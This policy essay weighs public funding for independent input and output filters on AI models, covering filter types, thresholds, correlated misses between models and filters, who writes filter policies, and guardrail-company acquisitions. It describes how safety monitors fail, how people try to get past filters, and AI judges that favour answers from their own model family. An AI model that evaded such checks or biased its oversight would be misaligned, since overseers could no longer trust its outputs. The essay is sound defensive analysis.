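# Subsidising independent input and output filters for AI systems

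## What input and output filters do and where they sit

An input or output filter is a program that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI model against a written policy, and acts on any text that breaks the policy. Engineers also call it a guardrail, safeguard or safety classifier. The filter is separate from the model it guards, which is called the base model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of AI researchers and practitioners hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University, describes such filters as widespread practice in most chat applications.

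The developer trains the base model, and the deployer offers a product built on it, such as a bank's customer service chatbot. Sometimes one company does both.

### One request, step by step

Meta's paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented an early language model trained to work as a filter. It includes the example of a user asking a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America.

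The input filter receives the question before the base model has produced anything, so it can check only the user's words and perhaps the earlier conversation. The question is harmless, so it passes. The base model then tells the user to go to the zoo and steal an animal. The output filter flags that answer as criminal planning, and the user gets a refusal instead. An input filter working alone would have let the whole exchange through. In the opposite case, a user asks for something harmful, the base model declines, and the output filter has nothing to stop. Some filters read the answer together with the request, since an answer like "yes, twice a day is fine" means little by itself.

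Whoever sets up the system decides what happens after a flag. The simplest choice is to block the item. According to Google's guidance for developers, blocking can leave the user with nothing, so most popular chatbots show a canned apology instead. François and colleagues add that a canned apology can itself do harm in some high-risk situations. It could, for example, harm someone who has just written about suicide. The system can also replace the content, either by removing personal details or by handing the request to a weaker model. It can escalate the item to a slower and better filter, to a human reviewer, or back to the user. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, asked users to approve consequential actions such as sending an email or making a payment. Or the system can log the item and let it through. Logs give the deployer evidence of how people use the product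 and how they try to get around its filters.

### How filters differ from safety training

Input and output filters are one of several ways to make a model safer. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into pre-training, alignment and inference, with safeguards at every stage. Before pre-training, developers clean the data by removing duplicates, private information and low-quality text. In alignment, they train the model further to behave as they want, which includes declining some requests. Input and output filters run at inference, when the finished model answers users.

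Safety training adjusts the same parameters that hold the base model's knowledge of chemistry or French, and nobody can extract the result and put it into another company's model. An engineer can remove, replace or adjust a filter without changing the base model. The system prompt, which is the set of instructions a deployer places ahead of every conversation, falls between the two. It needs no retraining, but it works only as far as the base model follows it.

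Filters are still useful when a model has had safety training and has a careful prompt. In its guidance, Google warns that such a model can still produce harmful output, and recommends classifiers as a further layer.

The subsidy question concerns live filters, but the same classifier can also work offline. A developer may use one to clean training data, build test sets or search old logs for problems. François and colleagues say the main difference is speed, because a live filter must answer quickly while an offline one can take its time. They suggest that a developer might run a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard in the live product and Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma offline.

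### The main types of filter

The simplest filters compare content with a list. A keyword filter looks for particular words or patterns, such as a run of digits shaped like a credit card number. It is fast and predictable, but the same word can appear in a threat and in a newspaper report of the threat. Hash matching does something similar for files. The program computes a short fingerprint of an image and looks it up in a database of fingerprints of known illegal material. PhotoDNA, which requires Microsoft's permission to use, finds known images of child sexual abuse this way. François and colleagues note that a hash database covers only material that somebody has already found and recorded. This is a serious limitation for generative AI, which is designed to produce new material.

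Small text classifiers learn from labelled examples and give each text a score. Many build on BERT, a family of language models that analyse text rather than write it. Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, has 86 million parameters, roughly an eightieth of the size of the first Llama Guard. Classifiers like this run quickly, but they handle complicated context poorly and pick up accidental patterns in their training data. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", even when the comments were neutral or supportive. This happened because those words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data.

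A language model can also serve as a filter. Inan and colleagues argued that existing moderation tools suited chatbots badly because they relied on small models, each enforced one fixed policy, and they did not separate the risks in a user's message from the risks in an AI's reply. The team built Llama Guard from a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. It receives a list of six categories of harm, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the AI's side. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories; the probability of that first word serves as a score. The team trained it on one machine with eight graphics processors. The dataset had 13,997 prompts with responses, a quarter of which were held back for testing, and only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide and self-harm. An organisation much smaller than Meta could therefore afford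 to build such a filter, though with so few examples in some categories, it may not work equally well in all of them. Google's guidance suggests that the cost could be even lower. A small model tuned on 200 examples of hate speech reached an F1 score of 0.80, where F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one number and 1 is perfect. However, hate speech in public comments is a fairly easy case, because examples are plentiful and labelling them does not require specialists such as virologists.

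Some filters read a policy that the deployer supplies. An ordinary classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains. Llama Guard's training partly addressed this problem. The team removed categories from the list at random and relabelled an item as safe if the category it violated had been removed, so that the model would learn to apply only the rules it was given. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that go further by taking any written policy, reasoning through it step by step and labelling the content. Anyone can download them under a permissive licence. OpenAI wrote the user guide with ROOST, which builds open-source safety tools. TechInformed, drawing on OpenAI's own report, notes that classifiers trained on large labelled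 datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time such a model needs can make it impractical to run on everything.

Programmable rule systems, such as NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, are frameworks for arranging checks. The deployer writes rules that set which checks run, in what order, and what happens when one fails. A rule might send every message through a classifier and also stop an AI agent from spending more than a set amount. François and colleagues list no performance results for either system, and a single result would be hard to interpret because a system's quality depends on the checks the deployer adds.

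### Thresholds, false positives and misses

Most of these filters produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the filter acts. This is the threshold. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule for an answer *y* with risk score *S(y)* and threshold *τ* as follows: if *S(y)* ≤ *τ*, the user receives *y*; otherwise the user receives nothing. (The team works at Enkrypt AI, which sells filters.)

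A filter can flag a harmless item, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items let through. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and an input filter scores each request between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Miss rate | False positive rate |
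|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 5% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold stops 15 more harmful requests a day but also blocks 445 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare in this example, about five in every six users blocked at the lower threshold had asked for nothing wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 5%. That trade-off might be acceptable for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, but almost certainly not for one that blocks swearing.

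The miss rate also does not measure how much harm reaches users. Kumar and colleagues describe their "residual risk" as the probability that a model generates harmful content and the filter then accepts it, but their formula gives only the probability that the filter accepts content given that it is harmful. The number of harmful answers that reach users is the miss rate multiplied by the number of harmful answers the base model produces. The same output filter therefore lets through more harm from a poorly trained base model than from a well-trained one.

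### One base model, two products

Because the filter is separate, a company can sell one base model with different filters. On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model with identical weights (trained parameters). Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported. Anthropic had released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the same plan in June.

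For cybersecurity, Fable's filter works in two stages. A very small classifier reads the base model's internal activations on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model for review. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers flagged requests instead of Fable.

The filter makes a large difference to what a customer can do. With safeguards off, the model wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic did not report a figure for Fable on that test. Fable's filters fired so consistently across the company's cyber evaluations that Anthropic considers its performance on such tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The filters also appear to hinder ordinary work. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement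 of the release, reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. The company says that interventions by the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results.

Anthropic has also improved the filter on a model already on sale without changing the model. It applied its newest biology safeguards to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than those Fable 5 launched with.

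All of these figures come from Anthropic, which builds both the model and the filter. If I were a buyer, I would conclude that the two are clearly separable products. It is much less clear whether an outsider could have supplied this particular filter, because its first stage depends on access to the base model's internals.

### Who supplies the filter now

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers. François and colleagues observe that most closed models offered this way include some built-in safety mechanism, such as input and output filters. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. A deployer who builds on one may benefit from any safety training the developer gave it, but has to find, test and install a filter, or go without.

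François and colleagues compared twenty filters in 2025, thirteen of which supported only English. They found no open, standard way to evaluate filters across languages and types of content, so deployers looking for a filter had to run their own tests. They also reported that tools often duplicated one another and didn't work together, which added to the time and cost of making a product safe.

Funding for filters currently comes mostly from developers or deployers. Under the proposal, governments, philanthropists or a pooled industry fund would pay for the filter separately from the base model, and someone other than the base model's developer would build it. No established programme goes by this name. Parts of the idea exist in related proposals and in projects like ROOST, and the case for it has to be assembled from those.

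## What it means for a filter to be independent

The word "independent" can mean four different things when applied to a filter, although it is natural to use it for any filter that someone other than the base model's developer builds. A funder who pays for one kind of independence does not automatically get the other three.

The most obvious kind of independence is organisational, meaning that the people who build the filter do not work for the base model's developer and their income does not depend on how well the model sells. A filter is architecturally independent if it needs only the text going in and out, not the base model's internal activations, so an engineer can replace it with another. It is statistically independent if it is no more likely to miss a harmful request that the base model would answer than one the base model would refuse. Its independence in rule-setting depends on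 who writes the policy it applies.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, define independence for robots that run on large AI models. They say a guardrail should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it monitors, and as little training data as possible. It should also work from the model's explicit outputs, such as a planned route, and use internal signals only where the model exposes them. This definition covers the architectural and statistical meanings of independence, but a funder would still have to decide who should own the guardrail and who should write its rules.

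### Why one kind does not guarantee another

Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to build a probe, a very small classifier that reads the base model's activations. The firm is a separate organisation, but the probe works with only that model. By contrast, Meta built both Llama Guard and the Llama models, but Llama Guard needs only text, so a deployer can attach it to a Llama model and replace it later. A funder who insists on text-only filters would exclude probes, which take little compute to run.

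A developer can also build a filter whose mistakes are largely unrelated to its model's without involving an outsider. For example, checking uploaded images against a hash database misses images that nobody has added to the database, which has little to do with what the base model finds difficult. A bank can write its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, even though OpenAI trained the filter. And a government could pay an outside firm to build a filter that enforces exactly the developer's own rules.

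Whether a filter is independent also depends on which base model it guards. Llama Guard is organisationally independent of a Mistral model but not of a Llama model. A programme that funds "independent filters" would therefore need to specify which models they should be independent of.

The hardest filters to classify are those that one group builds from another group's model. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-GUARD, which adds small trained adapters to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and leaves Llama's parameters frozen. If a deployer used the same Llama model as its chatbot, the filter and the base model would share nearly all their parameters. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output filter that the company Astroware AI trained on its own 46 written policies but built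 from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Filter, and the model it guards | Separate builder? | Needs only text? | Source of the policy | Shared origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, guarding Llama | No | Yes | Meta's categories, which a deployer can edit | Both come from Llama models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, guarding an OpenAI model | No | Yes | The deployer | OpenAI trained both |
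| LR-GUARD, guarding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Depends on who trains the adapters | Yes | Labels in the training data | Nearly all parameters |
| HaloGuard 2.0, guarding a Qwen model | Yes | Yes | Astroware | The filter started as a Qwen model |

A filter can still depend on an AI company when a nonprofit is involved. ROOST's work on the user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard may make the filter easier to adopt, but OpenAI trained it. A nonprofit could also follow Astroware's recipe and build a filter on Alibaba's Qwen. The nonprofit would have no commercial interest in the result, but the filter might fail to recognise things that Qwen had not learned, such as a Thai slang word for a drug.

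Two systems with shared origins may still make different mistakes. To find out, someone has to run both on the same harmful requests and count the mistakes they have in common.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose a harmful request has to get past both the base model, which is trained to refuse such requests, and a filter, and that each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the filter misses 10% of the requests that the base model would answer, so 1% of all harmful requests, or 100 in 10,000, get past both.

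Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the two miss rates, and let *r* be the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two layers miss exactly the same requests. The share that both layers miss is then:

joint miss rate = *q*₁*q*₂ + *r* √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) *q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

The first term is the probability that both layers miss a request if their mistakes are unrelated. The second is the covariance, which adds the overlap from shared mistakes. Whether a layer misses a given request is a yes-or-no variable with standard deviation √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and the covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

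At *r* = 0.5, 5.5% of harmful requests get past both layers. The filter still catches 90% of all harmful requests, but only 45% of those the base model would answer, which are the ones that matter. Even *r* = 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%.

A funder might therefore do better with a weaker filter that makes different mistakes. If the first filter misses 10% of harmful requests, adding a second that misses 30%, with no correlation between their misses, leaves a joint miss rate of 3%. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first filter's, leaves a joint miss rate of 5.5%.

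Two layers stop more harmless requests when their mistakes are unrelated than when they are positively correlated. Suppose each layer wrongly stops 5% of harmless requests, and a request has to pass both. With unrelated mistakes, the two layers together stop 9.75%. At *r* = 0.5 they stop about 7.4%, because they often stop the same requests.

### Evidence from independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions together and use the majority output. The calculation behind this method assumes that the versions fail independently.

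*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, where all of them were run on the same million test cases. Twenty-three of the 27 programs gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from unrelated failures at 127.

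Students who had never met made the same mistakes. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would lead people working separately to go wrong in the same places. They concluded only that the method might deliver less reliability than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

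In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases. About 115 such cases would be expected if the failures were unrelated.

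Using a different supplier reduced shared failures only a little. Ron and colleagues used the same correlation measure as *r* above to compare pairs of programs. Among pairs where both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 (65%) from the same coding agent failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) from different agents. Many of the faulty programs used one method of drawing a circle around three points where they needed another.

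Adding more versions still helped. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the failures, so outvoting it produced much of the gain. A filter could help in the same way if the base model is unusually bad at something. It would help much less with requests that are hard for everyone, such as a chemistry question that could come from a student or a poisoner.

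### Evidence from language models

Filters, like base models, are increasingly language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such models make the same mistakes. It compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both got a question wrong would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

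Models agreed on more of their mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. On the larger leaderboard, each factor was associated with a rise in agreement of around seven percentage points. Accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes than inaccurate ones, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the smaller company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

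These percentages cannot go straight into the formula for two layers. A filter's decision is either "safe" or "unsafe", so two filters that are both wrong about an item always agree. The relevant figure for filters is how often both are wrong about the same item. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this with CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For yes-or-no decisions by two equally accurate models, CAPA equals *r*.

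Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models marked written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

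This makes it doubtful that using an outside builder is enough to make a filter's mistakes unrelated to the base model's. But Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, not on harmful requests, and they say they have not shown that similarity causes the favouritism. If the most capable models have the most similar mistakes, a small filter might share fewer of them with a large base model than another large model would, though it would also make more mistakes of its own.

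Studies closer to safety filtering have mixed results. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. Across 7,489 judgments, the judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family of models, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign of favouritism in mental-health conversations. Its two judges, from OpenAI and Google, agreed about 60% of the time on replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 62% on replies from Google's Gemini 2.5. But with fewer than 600 replies from each of those models, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

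*Play Favorites* (2025), which looked at general scoring, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model answered questions that contained misleading cues, and a second model checked its work. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, a second Qwen model raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74%. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the better checker on three of the four kinds of cue. A filter from a different family therefore seems a sensible default, though it may not always do better.

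Kim, Chen and colleagues warn that choosing a guardrail from a different model family may not be enough to make it an independent check. Models such as Qwen, Llama, Gemini and GPT can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so a guardrail based on one of them may fail in the same places as a robot based on another. They give no measurements for robots, and call for better ways to quantify the shared risk of failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues found overlap between different companies' models, which fits this argument but does not show that training data is the cause.

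Training can also make two filters duplicate each other. Lenin and colleagues found that an output filter trained on ordinary data based its judgements mostly on the request and little on the answer. When they tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Such a filter adds little to an input filter, which has already checked the request. The team then trained it on 106,043 further answers designed to correct this problem. After they averaged the old and new versions, its mean F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. These are Astroware's results for its own product, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests filters in Southeast Asian languages, also found that a harmful request made filters more likely to flag a harmless answer.

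A funder could measure the overlap directly by running the base model and the filter separately on the same 10,000 harmful requests. If each missed 10% of them, the funder could easily tell 100 joint misses from 550. This method does not work for very rare failures. If each layer missed one request in 10,000, unrelated mistakes would produce one joint miss in 100 million requests, and no test set is that large. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made the same point about aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates. Funders should therefore be suspicious of claims that two layers together make a catastrophe almost impossible, particularly if the claims rest on multiplying two small failure rates.

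### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to choose the rules that a filter enforces. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of Anthropic's filters, which follow principles that Anthropic wrote. Paying an outsider to build the filter does not settle who should write the rules instead of the developer.

There is limited agreement about what counts as "harmful content". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found high disagreement between AI judges about the same output. The judges were more reliable on obvious harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

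One reason to have many policies is that different users need different filters. A hospital may want frank answers about overdoses that a homework app should block. Rules on gambling, alcohol or insults to religion vary by country, and a word that is harmless in one language may be a slur in another. François and colleagues call for decentralised safety tools that reflect different cultures and languages, and they complain that the communities most affected by AI harms have too little say. Existing filters do not serve everyone equally well. The best filter that *SEA-SafeguardBench* analysed still let through a substantial share of harmful material, and BlueDot cites a study in which Google's Perspective API was significantly more likely to rate text as toxic if it was in German.

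The obvious solution is a filter that reads a policy supplied by the deployer. According to Lenin and colleagues, Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Shieldstral can read such policies as well as gpt-oss-safeguard. But the deployer may have less control than it thinks. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges with different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when a definition differed from the one they had learned in training.

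The choice of training data can therefore amount to a choice of policy. In the LR-GUARD experiments, researchers trained versions of the same filter on three public datasets, and each version did best, relative to the other two, on the test set from its own dataset. On one set of chatbot conversations, the version trained on matching data reached an F1 score of 84, while the others reached about 70. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in topic and style, but some may come from differences over what counts as unsafe.

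Public funding makes a filter's independence more contentious. Suppose a government pays for a filter that becomes the default in most chatbots. Officials could then widen its definition of extremism to include criticism of the police. Users would see only a canned apology and could not tell whether a rule about explosives or one about politics had triggered it. This censorship could be harder to contest than a book ban, because a filter can block text before anyone has read it.

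Supporters of public funding can answer that these rules are already being written, often by private companies whose managers voters cannot remove. BlueDot worries about a small number of people encoding their values in very powerful systems, and that worry applies to companies as much as to ministries. A legislature could require a public programme to publish its policy, report its errors and hear appeals, whereas a company can keep its rules private.

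The danger of public funding depends largely on whether deployers can refuse the filter. A grant for a free filter that anyone can ignore, or load with a different policy, gives a government much less power than a law that makes its own filter compulsory. Intermediate options include requiring the filter in public contracts or privately suggesting that companies adopt it. Local control offers only partial protection, because the feature that lets a hospital allow frank talk about drugs also lets an authoritarian government block talk about an election.

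If trained habits are as persistent as Alloula and colleagues found, an editable policy will not fully remove the funder's influence, because whoever pays for the labels has already shaped the filter. A funder who wanted to stay out of rule-setting would do better to pay for several filters, with labels from different groups, and to publish those labels so others can check them. Public funding is easiest to defend for filters that target material illegal almost everywhere, such as images of child sexual abuse. It is much harder to defend for misinformation filters, because the government paying for them may also be the subject of the disputed claim.

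## The case for funding filters separately, and the objections

Supporters of a subsidy can argue that the companies that build and deploy AI systems pay for only part of the harm those systems cause, so they spend too little on preventing it. A filter is expensive to build but cheap to copy, so one subsidy can protect the users of many products, including those built on different companies' models. Supporters can also argue that small deployers and people who use open-weight models often lack a good filter, and that a filter builder with no model to sell has less reason to let harmful content through. Each step of this argument is open to objections, and the growing supply of free and commercial filters makes it harder to say what public money would add.

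### Companies pay for only part of the harm

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose someone pays for an image generator and uses it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The classmate bears most of the harm but had no part in the transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives this kind of imagery as an example of an externality. According to the review, companies also have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

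*Safe AI Made in the EU*, a 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Johannes Walter for the German research institute ZEW, similarly argues that a developer earns a great deal from a more capable model but pays only a fraction of the cost when the model fails.

There is little direct evidence that this happens in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same review, relied on economic theory and studies of other industries. These suggest that firms in highly competitive markets underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and products gain value as more people use them. General-purpose AI fits this description, but the review found no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market. It also noted that fear of losing users' trust could push companies to invest more in safety. François and colleagues add that reputational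 risk is often a key motive for safety work where regulation is still unsettled.

A sceptic can reply that companies already fix the failures their customers notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo, gives as examples chatbots that provide bad customer service and self-driving cars that crash. I think this objection is right about many harms, but its strength depends on who suffers. A bank loses money and customers if its chatbot leaks account numbers, so it will buy a filter to prevent that. It loses much less if a stranger uses the same chatbot to write a scam letter to pensioners, so the case for a subsidy is much stronger there.

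Shared safety work may go underfunded even without harm to outsiders. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one developer sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. The deployers bear the losses from accidents, through fines or damaged reputation. The developer bears none of these losses but can charge more for a safer model. Tsoy found that the developer may still invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it has to share the gain with deployers when they bargain over the fee. Competing deployers, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The main version of the model doesn't count harm to consumers from accidents and excludes catastrophic risks, so the externality would be an additional problem.

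### Filters are expensive to build and cheap to copy

A public good is something everyone can use, whether or not they have paid, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because it has these features. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only some of the benefits, and it may hope to benefit from other companies' spending instead.

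This argument applies less well to filters than to safety in general, because a seller can cut off a deployer who stops paying. Blomquist and colleagues use "club good" for something many people can share but its owner can withhold, such as a satellite network or an academic journal. A commercial filter is also a club good, so companies can make a living selling one. The public good is the reduction in harm. The classmate benefits when a filter blocks the fake picture, even though she never paid for the filter and may not know it exists.

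Some filters, such as the first Llama Guard, are inexpensive to build. A filter costs more if it needs virologists to label its data or has to work in thirty languages, and somebody has to keep paying to update it. Copying a filter is nearly free, but running it uses computing power on every message.

Supporters can still object to leaving filters to the market, because any price above the cost of copying excludes some users. A small charity that would gain $500 from a filter will not pay $2,000 for it. If the filter would also have prevented $10,000 of harm to other people, society loses far more than the seller would have lost by giving the charity a copy.

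### One filter can guard many models

When a government pays for safety training, the benefit is mostly limited to one developer's model. A text-only filter can stay in place when a deployer switches to another company's model, so funding it doesn't commit the government to one company.

However, a programme that pays only for portable filters would exclude probes like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, and might get worse protection against some hazards for its money.

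Some of the subsidy may also end up with developers. In Tsoy's model, a developer that charges a subscription captures a share of each deployer's gain equal to its bargaining power. If that share is one half and a free filter makes access to the model worth $2,000 more to a deployer, the developer could raise its fee by $1,000. This is less of a problem for open-weight models, which deployers can often use without paying the developer. Outsiders still benefit even if the fee rises, because the filter stops the scam letter however the developer and deployer split the $2,000.

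### Small deployers and open-weight users lack good filters

François and colleagues point out that the lack of compatible tools most affects people who build with open models, because most closed models come with some filtering. This is a large group. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, reported that its generative AI repositories grew from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. Many of those are probably variations on a few popular models, and nobody knows how many run in real products.

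The obvious objection is that a free filter won't stop people who download a model to cause harm, because they won't install it. A subsidy can help only those who want a filter, such as a clinic that runs an open-weight model to keep patient records on site.

That clinic can already download Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard for free. If it has no filter because nobody on its staff can install and test one, another free model will not help much. The clinic would gain more from a tested package that works with its existing software. The case for a new filter is stronger where the free ones work badly, as they do in many languages other than English.

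### A builder with no model to sell has better incentives

A developer has conflicting incentives when deciding how strict to make its own filter. Each false alarm annoys a paying customer, and a strict filter can lower the model's benchmark scores, as Anthropic thinks Fable's did. A filter that is too loose risks a scandal, but the developer might decide that a scandal is unlikely.

An independent builder has no model to protect, but it still has customers. If it sells its filter to deployers, it will hear the same complaints about blocked messages, and it can win business by exaggerating the dangers. This suggests that who pays the builder, and for what, may matter as much as who owns it.

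*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study a related problem, the behaviour of private regulators that a government licenses to check AI companies. Each regulator chooses whether to be careful or lax. In the paper's main example, being careful costs one unit more and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax regulator catches none. The government has 1.2 units to pay each regulator.

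If the government pays regulators only when they catch an unsafe company, the scheme fails. AI companies behave safely when they see that their regulator is careful, so a careful regulator catches nobody and loses the one unit it spent on checking, while a lax regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore learn to be lax, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back if the government finds that it missed something. A careful regulator then keeps its payment of 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2, while a lax one lets unsafe companies through and loses its payment.

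A funder would make the same mistake by paying a filter builder for each message blocked. A good filter may deter people from sending harmful messages, which would reduce the builder's income. The builder could also earn more by blocking harmless messages, an incentive the model doesn't include. The comparison is also loose because a filter builder cannot fine anyone or slow a company down. The recommended scheme works only if the government can find the failures that a regulator missed. For filters, the funder would have to pay someone else to look for harmful answers that got through.

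Bova and colleagues also asked whether start-ups in such a market could avoid being bought by AI companies, and filter builders now face a similar question.

### The market in late 2026

Deployers have many filters to choose from. Meta, OpenAI and Google all offer some for free. CyberSecTools' *LLM Guardrails Tools*, an online directory, lists 36 products for protecting applications built on language models, 33 of them commercial and three free.

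Larger companies have been buying the start-ups that make these products. In an early deal in 2025, Snyk bought Invariant Labs (Tech.eu, *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs*, 2025). Greg Otto of CyberScoop described several more deals that September as a flurry, and Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists the prices, some of which are estimates. In 2026, Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026) and Fortinet bought Virtue AI (SecurityWeek, *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) also covers that year's buying, and Harvey (2026), which makes AI tools for lawyers, announced its own purchase.

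| Company bought | Buyer | Announced | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | Snyk, a security company | June 2025 | – |
| CalypsoAI | F5, a security and networking company | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks, a security and networking company | September 2025 | $300–350 million |
| Lakera | Check Point, a security company | September 2025 | About $300 million |
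| Pangea | CrowdStrike, a security company | September 2025 | $260 million |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, a software platform | August 2026 | – |
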